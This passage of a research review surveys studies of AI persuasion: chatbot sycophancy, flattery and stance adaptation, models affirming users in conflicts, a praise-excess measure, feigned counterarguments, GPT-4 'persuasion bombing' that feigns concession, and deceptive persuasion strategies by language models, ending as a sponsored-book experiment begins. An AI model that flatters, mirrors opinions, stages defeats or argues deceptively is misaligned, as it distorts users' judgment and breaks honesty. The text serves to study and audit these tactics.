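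When the researchers had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, prominent use of sources and numbers had almost no relationship with attitude change. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, while rebutting the participant's views had a negative one. These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person already agrees, and may argue most with the people who are hardest to persuade. The ratings also measured how prominent evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. But the instruction to give more facts was tested in a randomised comparison, and its weak results there show that it doesn't help every model.

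### Getting people to talk

All of these experiments paid people to take part. Outside a survey, a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people, but a chatbot can persuade only those who choose to talk to it. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried recruiting people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. One advertisement, which offered a dollar for having a conversation, reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than 1 percent, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

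The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person it persuaded, depending on how a campaign recruited people, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This ranking depends on counting the chatbot's full survey effect while assuming that an advertisement would have only 1 percent of its survey effect in real life. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, whose median estimate was 14 percent.

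The survey effect of the human video after five weeks was about 5 percentage points, so 1 percent of it is 0.05 points. At five cents per viewing, this gives:

cost per person persuaded = $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

With the experts' median estimate, the effect is 0.7 points and the cost falls to $0.05 / 0.007, or about $7. Advertisements would then be far cheaper than the chatbot, even if the chatbot worked as well on the public as it did on paid volunteers. The more persuasive models of 2026 would narrow that gap, but to match the advertisements' cost they would need to be about seven times as effective per conversation, or getting people to use them would have to cost much less.

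## Judging generated praise

Persuasive software also praises people. A walking app may congratulate users on a good week to please them and keep them walking. Whether the praise is a stock phrase or a generated compliment, users can learn something about their performance from it only if they would have received less praise for doing worse.

### Flattery from a computer that couldn't judge

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received praise that appeared to reflect how well they were doing, another received flattery, and a third received generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance because, as Nass and Yen recall in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, the researchers had told them that the computer could not evaluate their work.

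Compared with people who received generic feedback, those in the flattery group still felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the computer and the experience of working with it higher. People who received apparently sincere praise responded in much the same way. According to Nass and Yen, participants even considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one.

With about 14 people per group, the experiment is better evidence that flattery had an effect than that sincerity made no difference. Even if the sincere and flattering computers had received identical average ratings, a true gap of three-quarters of a standard deviation in either direction would still fit the data. Later brain research suggests that sincerity does matter. Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Sincere praise and flattery* that brain areas linked to reward responded more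 strongly to sincere praise.

*Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) offers a reason why people might accept empty compliments from a machine. In five studies of service robots in shops, consumers were more receptive to flattery from robots than from people, although they preferred sincere praise to come from people. They suspected human flatterers of wanting something but saw no motive in a robot, even though the shop that installed it profits from what it sells.

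### What a model can add

Prewritten praise has to suit everyone who might receive it. *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* describes a robot that encouraged toddlers every ten seconds as they tried to fit a disk onto a stick. It said each child's name, followed by a phrase such as "you're working hard". The researchers chose phrases that would sound appropriate whether or not the child succeeded, so the praise didn't indicate how the child had done.

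A language model can mention details that no template writer could have foreseen. *Generative Confidants (2026)*, a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, includes a chat with someone called Leigh, who had submitted a research proposal in difficult circumstances and was unhappy with its quality. The model wrote that submitting it was "monumental" and showed how resilient Leigh was. Many participants felt comforted or motivated after such chats.

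Details like these can make praise sound considered, but they show only that the model used what the person wrote. The reply to Leigh praised the act of submitting the proposal but did not assess the proposal. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest a way to see the problem. Someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming answer, as will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

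People can recognise canned praise when they see the same phrase twice. Generated praise may be just as indiscriminate, but its wording changes each time, so people can't recognise it by repetition.

### Compliments and shifting opinions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separated two parts of it: complimenting the user, and stance adaptation, which means shifting the system's stated opinion towards the user's during a conversation.

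In the study, 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all running on GPT-4o and using the same background information. The chats lasted about six minutes on average. Each chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two then adopted that opinion, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The other two kept presenting both sides.

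Each pair had one complimentary chatbot and one neutral chatbot that avoided praise and emotion. The complimentary one was instructed to use a warm tone and given phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", so even its generated praise included some stock compliments.

Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by answering questions such as whether it seemed to be pretending in order to please them. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more authentic.

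| Tone | Shifted towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Shifting its opinion lowered the complimentary chatbot's authenticity score by 0.48 points and raised the neutral chatbot's by 0.38. Sun and Wang's analysis suggests that these changes in perceived authenticity reduced trust in the complimentary chatbot and increased trust in the neutral one. This applied to trust in the chatbot's competence, emotional trust and willingness to use it again.

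The evidence that tone reverses the effect is reasonably good (p = 0.033), but the gap for either tone alone does not clearly differ from zero. The averages have standard errors of about 0.2, which gives each gap a standard error of nearly 0.3. The result for trust is weaker still, because it depends on a statistical link between authenticity and trust. People rated both after the chat, so some may have found the chatbot authentic because they already trusted it.

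The difference in tone was also subtle. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral ones 4.81. The neutral chatbots were more formal too, so the lack of praise may not be the only reason people reacted differently.

### Why quiet agreement is harder to catch

Participants' comments help explain the pattern. Among those whose chatbot both complimented them and adopted their opinion, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". But one person whose neutral chatbot had adopted his opinion saw the agreement as a response to his arguments, saying "I think I was making good points".

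Compliments are a familiar sign of flattery, so they can prompt people to use their persuasion knowledge. Agreement in a neutral tone looks like a response to a good argument, and it gives people less to resist. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the chatbots that shifted their opinion and 2.75 with those that kept presenting both sides.

Someone who sees only one conversation can't easily tell that the system would have agreed with the opposite view. A sceptic who reads about sensor failures doesn't know that an enthusiast read only about preventing accidents. Every claim in both chats may be true, in which case checking the facts wouldn't reveal the problem. Bystanders can rarely reveal it either. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flattery often has an audience that may ridicule it, while conversations with AI usually take place in private.

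An auditor can detect stance adaptation by running the same conversation twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and comparing the system's final positions. Searching transcripts for compliments would miss it. A system can also adapt its stance without being told to agree. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, chatbots told to oppose the user still drifted towards the user's side.

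Sun and Wang found no overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 72.9 percent kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral chatbot that adopted their view, compared with 57.1 percent after talking to the neutral, balanced one. With only about 50 such people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

### Affirmation in personal conflicts

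Larger experiments show more clearly that agreement can influence people's judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts between people, such as quarrels with friends or relatives. The researchers first selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, using only cases in which the community had decided that the poster was. On average, 11 language models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of these cases.

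The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either affirming or disapproving. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

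| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After disapproving replies, 75 percent of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent after affirming ones.

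The effects were smaller in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. Nobody had independently judged who was right in those conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to become more confident. In the imagined conflicts, affirmation made people more confident about conduct that the forum had condemned.

People also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the experiments on style and live chat, affirmation raised trust in the model's competence by 6 to 8 percent, trust in its integrity by 6 to 9 percent, and willingness to use it again by 13 percent. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore tend to choose the model that left people less willing to apologise.

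These experiments don't show how much affirmation changes people's views compared with a neutral reply. The gaps could arise because affirmation made people more confident, disapproval made them less confident, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral comparison but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

One likely reason for the effects is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Affirmation changed people's judgment of the conflict about as much in a machine-like style as in a friendly one. But it raised their trust in the model's integrity by 0.57 points less when the style was friendly. This difference is barely statistically significant, though it fits Sun and Wang's finding that warmth can make agreement look less genuine.

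The earlier *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found the opposite effect on trust. People who had seen sycophantic answers relied on the model less and reported trusting it less afterwards. The type of task may explain the difference. Carro's participants used the model to answer questions, where they might notice a mistake, while a quarrel rarely has an answer that anyone can look up.

### Separating validation from one-sided facts

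A sycophantic reply can make people feel good about their opinion and give them new reasons to hold it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested these effects separately in the last of its three experiments, which had 3,285 participants in total.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used the model without special instructions. For other groups, the researchers told it either to affirm the person's views or to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

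Affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. The affirming chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the affirming and challenging chatbots supplied facts about the issue, while others only validated the person or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while people's enjoyment came from validation.

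Removing the compliments from a sycophantic chatbot could therefore make it less enjoyable without making it much less influential. Nor does a neutral tone make stance adaptation harmless, since Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot still gave people only the arguments for their own side. Asking users how much they enjoyed a conversation would be a poor way to find out whether it had distorted their views.

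### Measuring excessive praise

Counting compliments isn't enough to measure flattery, because some praise is deserved. A five-year-old who solves a sum may have earned an enthusiastic reply that would be absurd for an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, built a measure called SyPr that takes this into account. It compares the quality of a contribution, V, with the quality expected from that person, E. Both run from 0 to 1. The praise that the contribution warrants is:

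W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises when people exceed expectations but never passes the limit α. If P is the praise in the reply, the excess is:

excess = max(0, P − W)

Suppose that α is 1, β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 4, and that a child and an engineer both solve the same sum, so V is 1. If the child's expected score is 0.2, the warranted praise is σ(1.2), or 0.77. If the engineer's expected score is 0.95, the warranted praise is σ(−1.8), or 0.14. A reply with a praise score of 0.7 is then acceptable for the child but 0.56 too high for the engineer. SyPr does this calculation separately for praise of the person, their effort and their work, then adds the weighted results.

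Two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies was excessive, and the team used some of these judgments to set the formula's values. On the remaining replies, SyPr scored a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen acceptable one 92 percent of the time. The figure was 85 percent when measuring only the amount of praise and 70 percent when asking GPT-5.4 to judge the replies.

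The researchers also asked two experienced schoolteachers, who knew nothing about the formula, to judge the praise. Against their judgments, SyPr's figure fell to 84 percent, still better than the alternatives. But the teachers agreed only moderately with each other (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45). Praise doesn't become excessive at any objective point, and a primary school might reasonably set the limit higher than a law firm would.

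Vennemeyer and colleagues applied the measure to four models, using invented users of differing ability. The table shows how often replies contained excessive praise when the user only made a contribution and when the user also asked for an opinion.

| Model | Contribution alone | Contribution and "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
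| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Every model gave more flattery when asked for an opinion, although the contributions were the same. Asking a chatbot to evaluate one's work may therefore make the evaluation less reliable.

The subject mattered even more. Claude praised users excessively in 0.3 percent of replies about chemistry and 1.3 percent of those about economics, but in 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning, and DeepSeek in 67.7 percent. Excessive praise was rare where answers were clearly right or wrong. When a coaching app comments on someone's reasons for skipping a workout, there is no clearly right or wrong answer to check against.

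The models' praise also varied too little with the quality of the work. When GPT-5.4's replies were sorted by how much praise was warranted, the average warranted amount was about 200 times higher in the top tenth than in the bottom tenth, but actual praise was only about four times higher. Most of the excess praise described ordinary contributions as insightful. For example, Claude said the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" had a "poetic, contemplative quality."

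A user can run a rough version of this test by submitting a good draft and a deliberately bad one in separate chats. If both receive similar compliments, the user can learn little about either draft from them.

SyPr measures only explicit praise in the text of a reply, not the reply's effect on the reader. Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot, which adopted people's opinions without complimenting them, could therefore score zero. Checking a system for sycophancy requires a separate test of whether it adopts users' opinions.

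### Generated praise against canned praise

No published experiment appears to have compared generated praise with canned praise directly. One of the closest studies is *Using AI to Care (2025)*, in which half the learners on a digital fabrication course received motivational messages written with GPT-3 and based on their blog posts and reports of how they felt. But instructors revised the messages, and the study didn't compare them with canned praise.

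Subtracting the effect of flattery in 1997 from its effect in 2026 wouldn't give a valid estimate of the difference, because the experiments measured effects against different baselines. Fogg and Nass compared flattery with generic feedback, Sun and Wang compared stance adaptation with balanced information, and Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval. The same affirming text will probably seem to have a larger effect when compared with disapproval than with a bland message.

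The experiments also measured different outcomes. The 1997 experiment measured mood, people's views of their own performance and their opinion of the computer, while the 2026 experiments measured authenticity, trust and willingness to apologise. Converting the results to standard deviations would put them on the same scale, but a better mood still wouldn't be equivalent to a stronger belief that one was right in a quarrel.

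The flattery group in 1997 knew that the computer couldn't evaluate them, but people who use a language model today may reasonably believe that it can. That belief could make generated praise more convincing than canned praise, even if the wording were the same.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write something short, such as an argument for a local policy, and having independent judges score it. They would then randomly give each writer one of four replies: stock praise, generated praise that mentions details of the text, a stock acknowledgement, or a generated reply that mentions such details without praise. Comparing the two kinds of praise, and then the two replies without praise, would show whether the details make praise itself more effective or make any reply more welcome. The researchers should also ask writers to estimate their own scores, because praise that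 ignores quality may please everyone but mislead the weakest writers most.

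## Judging counterarguments the system does not mean

People who distrust constant praise may trust a system more if it sometimes disagrees with them. A designer can exploit this with feigned counterarguments, objections that the system raises to win agreement rather than because its reasoning supports them. These are harder to judge than praise because good advice also includes objections, often in the same words.

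### Planted objections, staged defeats and token doubts

Suppose a walking app promotes a coaching plan that costs £10 a month. It could use any of three kinds of feigned counterargument.

A planted objection is a weak objection that the system raises to refute it. The app might write, "You may feel too old for coaching, but some of our members are over 80." This message leaves out the much stronger objection that people walk just as much with the free version. An honest app would raise that objection and stop recommending the plan if there were no good answer.

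A staged defeat is a disagreement that the system drops so that the user feels persuasive. For example, an app advises against evening walks, the user replies that she likes evenings, and the app says she has changed its mind. It then offers her the plan it would have offered anyway. An honest app would change its advice only for a relevant reason. If the advice was based on the danger of dark streets, the fact that her streets are well lit would be a relevant reason, but her liking for evenings would not.

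A token doubt is a minor criticism of the system's own recommendation that makes the system look balanced, such as "The weekly summaries could be shorter, but this plan is right for you." An honest system would mention a drawback that might put some people off, such as that the plan takes five free evenings a week.

Checking facts wouldn't expose any of these tactics reliably. The app may well have members over 80, and its summaries may be too long.

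### Evidence that tells them apart

This distinction matters even if a language model has no beliefs, because an auditor can test whether an objection could have changed the recommendation and whether the system would have written it regardless of the facts.

| Tactic | Evidence that the counterargument is feigned |
|---|---|
| Planted objection | When someone asks separately for the best case against the plan, the system gives stronger objections that it had left out |
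| Staged defeat | The system gives way to poor replies as readily as to good ones |
| Token doubt | The system mentions only trivial faults, even when it has information about serious ones |

The operator's instructions to the model would be more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. A model may also have learned the habit in training, in which case the instructions would not show it.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged two moral dilemmas, including whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five others. ChatGPT had written an argument against each possible answer in advance, so every participant received a counterargument whatever they decided. Afterwards, the researchers explained that the AI had not found their judgment incorrect. The arguments may have been good, but participants could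 not infer anything about the quality of their own answers from the fact that they had received one.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) offers a way to test whether a model drops a disagreement for good reason. Kim and Khashabi collected multiple-choice questions on which language models gave conflicting answers. They then showed a model the rival answer, either as a user's follow-up or alongside its own answer for it to judge. Models accepted the rival answer more often when it came from a user, even though the argument was the same. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to give way, even when the reasoning was wrong. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal critiques did.

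Kim and Khashabi also measure how often a model concedes when its first answer was right and, separately, when it was wrong. These two rates determine how strongly a concession suggests that the user is right. Suppose the model and the user are each right in half of their disagreements. If the model concedes in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong and 70 percent of the cases where it was right, the chance that a user it concedes to is right is 80 / (80 + 70), or 53 percent. If it concedes in only 10 percent of the cases where it was right, the chance rises to 80 / (80 + 10), or 89 percent.

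The models in this experiment hadn't invented their first answers in order to abandon them, so the results show that they deferred too readily, not that they lost the argument on purpose. In either case, winning the argument is poor evidence that the user is right.

### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for a conclusion, with two-sided messages, which also include arguments against it. On average, the two persuade about equally well. O'Keefe and Hoeken give a pooled correlation of −0.002 between message type and persuasion, from 107 studies with 20,111 participants.

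That average combines two opposite effects. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports from an earlier meta-analysis that messages refuting the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while messages that only mentioned those arguments were less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies). On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, these correlations amount to a gain of about 4 points and a loss of about 2.5.

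*Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* found the same order, as did *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with 17 different messages. Results vary widely from study to study, though. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that the correlation in a new study of two-sided messages could plausibly fall between −0.28 and 0.27.

These findings suggest that planted objections can work, because they come with a refutation. But the pooled results don't separate weak objections from strong ones, so they give no reason to think a planted objection works better than an honest answer to a serious one. The 2002 paper argues that honest advocacy and persuasive success often go together, although it accepts that some dubious tactics succeed. It also notes that the advantage of strong arguments grows when people examine a message closely. A planted objection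 is therefore likely to work best on readers who don't think of a stronger objection themselves.

There is less support for using token doubts to make the rest of a message more believable, because the system mentions a fault without answering it. *The impact of refutation on credibility* reports an experiment with 853 teenagers in which messages against binge drinking and marijuana were more credible when they refuted the opposing argument than when they left it unanswered, although the effect depended on the issue and the tone. Admitting a trivial fault may do less harm than admitting a serious one, but neither the pooled results nor this experiment isolates trivial faults.

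Inoculation research raises a further concern. The idea is that, like a vaccine, exposure to weakened objections helps people resist stronger ones later. In an early experiment, McGuire (1961) used two kinds of defensive message, each about 600 words long. Supportive messages gave reasons for a belief, while refutational ones raised objections to it and answered them. Participants rated their agreement with four statements of the belief on a 15-point scale. The main test in such experiments is how well the belief survives a later attack.

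A planted objection has the same structure as a refutational defence, a method that doesn't require the belief to be true. Someone who has read the app's answer to a weak objection may be less open when a friend later points out that the free version works just as well. This would happen only if the protection extends to objections the message didn't mention. A study that measured opinions only right after the message would miss the effect.

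### Concessions as a habit of style

Generated essays often acknowledge and answer opposing views, but partly as a matter of routine. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five leading models with essays people had written on the same questions, either short pieces for *The New York Times* or longer ones for *Boston Review*. A model labelled each paragraph by its role. A concession grants that an opposing concern has some force, a rebuttal answers an opposing position, and a proposal recommends a course of action.

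In the short essays, 6.3% of models' three-paragraph sequences were a thesis, a supporting paragraph and then a rebuttal, compared with 2.3% of people's. The table shows how often one kind of paragraph followed another.

| Sequence | Short essays: people | Short essays: models | Long essays: people | Long essays: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession, then proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
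| Concession, then support for the thesis | 47.1% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Rebuttal, then proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Rebuttal, then more rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

In short essays, models were about twice as likely as people to go straight from conceding a point to recommending something. In long essays that difference was small, and models gave more space to rebuttals than people did. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models conceded that basic hygiene matters and then recommended moderation, while only two of the nine human writers did so.

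A concession that appears in the same place on almost any topic is weak evidence that the objection influenced the conclusion. It doesn't show bad faith either, because a writer can follow a standard structure and still weigh objections seriously.

Expressions of understanding can be just as routine. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 reply to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They used automatic classifiers to detect nine social signals in the replies, such as sharing knowledge, showing support and expressing trust. Nearly all the generated replies expressed trust in the person, often opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second least common signal among human replies that had changed the poster's mind.

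In 83 percent of cases, paid raters thought the generated reply was more likely to change the poster's view than the successful human one. But the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the human replies had already changed the posters' views. The models are also old, so newer ones may open their replies differently. When nearly every reply includes a claim of understanding, readers can't use that claim to tell which replies address the argument.

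### Apologies without a change of mind

A model can also concede a point in words without changing its conclusion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check GPT-4's work. They had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership. It would write "You are correct in your assessment" and go on defending the original answer.

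The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Stackpole (2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, so the 72 who tried to check the model's work may have been a minority. Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation could be reasonable. Asking a model to justify its answer also invites more justification. The consultants chose when to push back, and the account describes no comparison group that asked neutral questions, so the study can't show how much of the escalation came from being challenged.

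GPT-4's persistence seems to conflict with Kim and Khashabi's finding that models give in too easily, but the tasks may explain the difference. Kim and Khashabi's simulated users proposed a specific alternative answer that the model could adopt, while many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification. In both settings, the tone of the reply did not reliably show whether the model had good reason to keep or change its answer. Users can protect themselves by writing down the recommendation before they challenge it and then checking what, if anything, has changed.

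### Eight deceptive strategies

*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on deceptive arguments by language models. It analyses 3,360 messages from four model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek), all written under instructions that allowed deception. People and models independently labelled the deceptive patterns, and experts reduced 79 candidate strategies to eight.

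| Strategy | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invented facts or selective data |
| Logical fallacies | Reasons that don't support the conclusion |
| Topic manipulation | Attacks on a distorted version of the opposing view, or on the people who hold it |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Vague claims that others must disprove |
| Emotional manipulation | Fear, pity or hope in place of reasons |
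| Appeal to social norms | Majority opinion or tradition in place of reasons |
| Manipulative framing | Loaded words and metaphors that bias the reader's interpretation |
| Authority misuse | Invented or misused expert support |

To test these strategies, the researchers randomly divided 602 people into ten groups. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single strategy, one read arguments that combined three, and a control group read arguments based only on facts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the arguments, which were 250 to 300 words long. Each person read arguments on ten topics, such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat. Five of the arguments supported the person's existing view and five opposed it.

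The researchers scored each attempt with a persuasion success index:

PSI = S × D × (agreement after − agreement before)

The score is S × D × the change in agreement, which people rate from 1 to 7. S is 1 for people who started out agreeing with the claim and −1 for those who disagreed. D is 1 if the argument supported their view and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who drops from 6 to 4 after reading an opposing argument scores 1 × −1 × (−2), or 2. A positive score means the person moved toward the argument's position.

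Information manipulation succeeded in 69.7 percent of attempts to oppose someone's view and 35.2 percent of attempts to reinforce it. For uncertainty exploitation, the figures were 57.3 and 28.2 percent. Part of the gap between opposing and reinforcing may come from the scale, because someone who already answers 7 can't agree any more strongly. The comparison with the control group's factual arguments is more informative. Among opposing arguments, only these two strategies changed opinions significantly more than the factual ones did. Combining strategies worked no better than using the strongest one alone.

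Opposing arguments were less persuasive to people who knew more about the topic and to people who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. General trust in AI made no detectable difference.

The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read arguments that used the two most effective strategies. Several distrusted the details but were still persuaded by the overall story. One dismissed a statistic as "too absurdly high" but found the situation plausible without the numbers. Another, who had strongly opposed a ban on sales of petrol cars, doubted the pollution figures but became neutral. People who spotted a false number could therefore still be persuaded by the argument it supported. With only ten participants, these interviews can suggest how the persuasion worked but not how common this response is.

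Topic manipulation is the closest of the eight strategies to a planted objection because it includes refuting a distorted version of the other side's case. It succeeded in 39.0 percent of attempts to oppose someone's view and didn't significantly outperform the factual arguments. This is weak evidence against the power of planted objections, because the strategy also includes personal attacks and changes of subject. With about 60 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

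Nobody could reply to these arguments, so the study couldn't test staged defeats. Some participants in the think-aloud study wanted to hear both sides or have the model point out flaws in their reasoning. Yeo and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could meet such requests with an "illusion of balanced reasoning", leaving users convinced they had considered both sides. Their experiment did not test this prediction.

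### Would generated versions work better than scripted ones?

No published experiment appears to have compared feigned counterarguments that a model generates with scripted ones. Cima and colleagues compared tailored and generic replies to toxic comments, but those replies openly stated a real objection. Any claim that generation makes feigned counterarguments more effective is therefore an inference. It has little support, because the average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was near zero in the studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled.

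The inference is most plausible for staged defeats. A scripted chatbot can answer every reply with "Good point, you've convinced me", but the line will sound odd if the user has asked a question. A model can restate the user's reason and appear persuaded by it. This might backfire, since a chatbot in Sun and Wang's experiment seemed less authentic when it combined compliments with stance adaptation. For planted objections, a model could pick a weak doubt that the user had already mentioned, though a good template can cover the common doubts. Token doubts need the least adaptation, so a fixed sentence may work as well as a generated one.

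An experiment on planted objections would need four groups. Two would read scripted messages and two would read generated ones. Within each pair, one group's messages would answer the strongest objection and the other's would answer only a weak one. Independent experts would rank the objections beforehand, and the human writers would have the same facts as the model and the same chance to revise. Every message would need the same label, because people may be more receptive to opposing views credited to AI, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports. The researchers would then calculate:

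added effect = (generated weak − generated strong) − (scripted weak − scripted strong)

Each term is a group's average change in attitude. Comparing only the two groups that read weak objections wouldn't be enough, because generated text might also be more persuasive when it answers strong ones. Measuring a difference between two differences takes twice as many people per group as a simple comparison. The study would need about 780 people per group, or 3,100 in total, to detect an added effect of 3 points, assuming a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers. A week later, everyone should read the strongest objection, to test whether people who read a weak one first had become more resistant to it.

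Studying staged defeats requires live conversation. Researchers could randomly assign people to a scripted chatbot or a language model. Half of the chatbots and half of the language models would concede to any reply, and the rest only to replies that contain a relevant reason. The comparison should focus on people whose replies lack a relevant reason, since only they would be treated differently under the two rules. They would write their replies before the rule took effect, so the groups would remain comparable. The researchers should measure attitudes and also ask people how strong their own argument was, because a staged defeat could leave someone's opinion unchanged and still make them overconfident in a bad argument.

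## Whether users notice they are being steered

People can guard against an empty compliment or a planted objection only if they notice it. In the largest experiment on this question, a chatbot steered people towards sponsored books, and fewer than a quarter of them said they had noticed any bias. Other studies report much higher figures, partly because they asked about different things and partly because their questions revealed the answer.

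### Four things a user might notice

Suppose a shoe company's walking app shows a user a message saying that worn trainers could injure her knees. She might realise that a machine wrote the message, that it is meant to persuade her, that it appeals to her fear of injury, or that the company profits if she believes it. She could notice any one of these without noticing the others.

| What a user might notice | How researchers measure it |
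|---|---|
| A machine wrote the text | They ask people whether they dealt with a person or a machine, or which of two texts is generated |
| The text is trying to persuade | They ask whether the system favoured an option or tried to influence a choice |
| Which tactic it uses | They ask people what seems manipulative and compare the answers with what the system did |
| Whose interest it serves | They ask who gains from the advice or who is responsible for it |

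Users who know that a machine wrote a text may still not notice that it is steering them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed policies with a chatbot, and 98 percent of those who saw no label still knew that they had talked to an AI. It is harder to recognize AI writing in a single message. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone who read the generated arguments about assault weapons thought a human had written them.

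In the same chatbot experiment, 29.5 percent of people who had seen no AI label said they remembered one. Some may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't ask about a label that didn't exist. Asking "Did you notice any bias?" can produce false reports in the same way, because it suggests that there was bias to notice. An open question, such as "What did you think of the recommendations?", doesn't suggest this, but it misses people who noticed something and didn't mention it.

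Researchers can correct for false reports by putting the same question to people whom the system did not steer:

share who really noticed = (R − F) / (1 − F)

R is the share of steered people who say they noticed, and F is the share of unsteered people who say the same. The formula assumes that people who noticed nothing are equally likely in both groups to say they did.

### The sponsored-book experiments

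*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put adverts into its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if the chatbot itself tried to sell products.

They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The system randomly made a fifth of the books it displayed sponsored. Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

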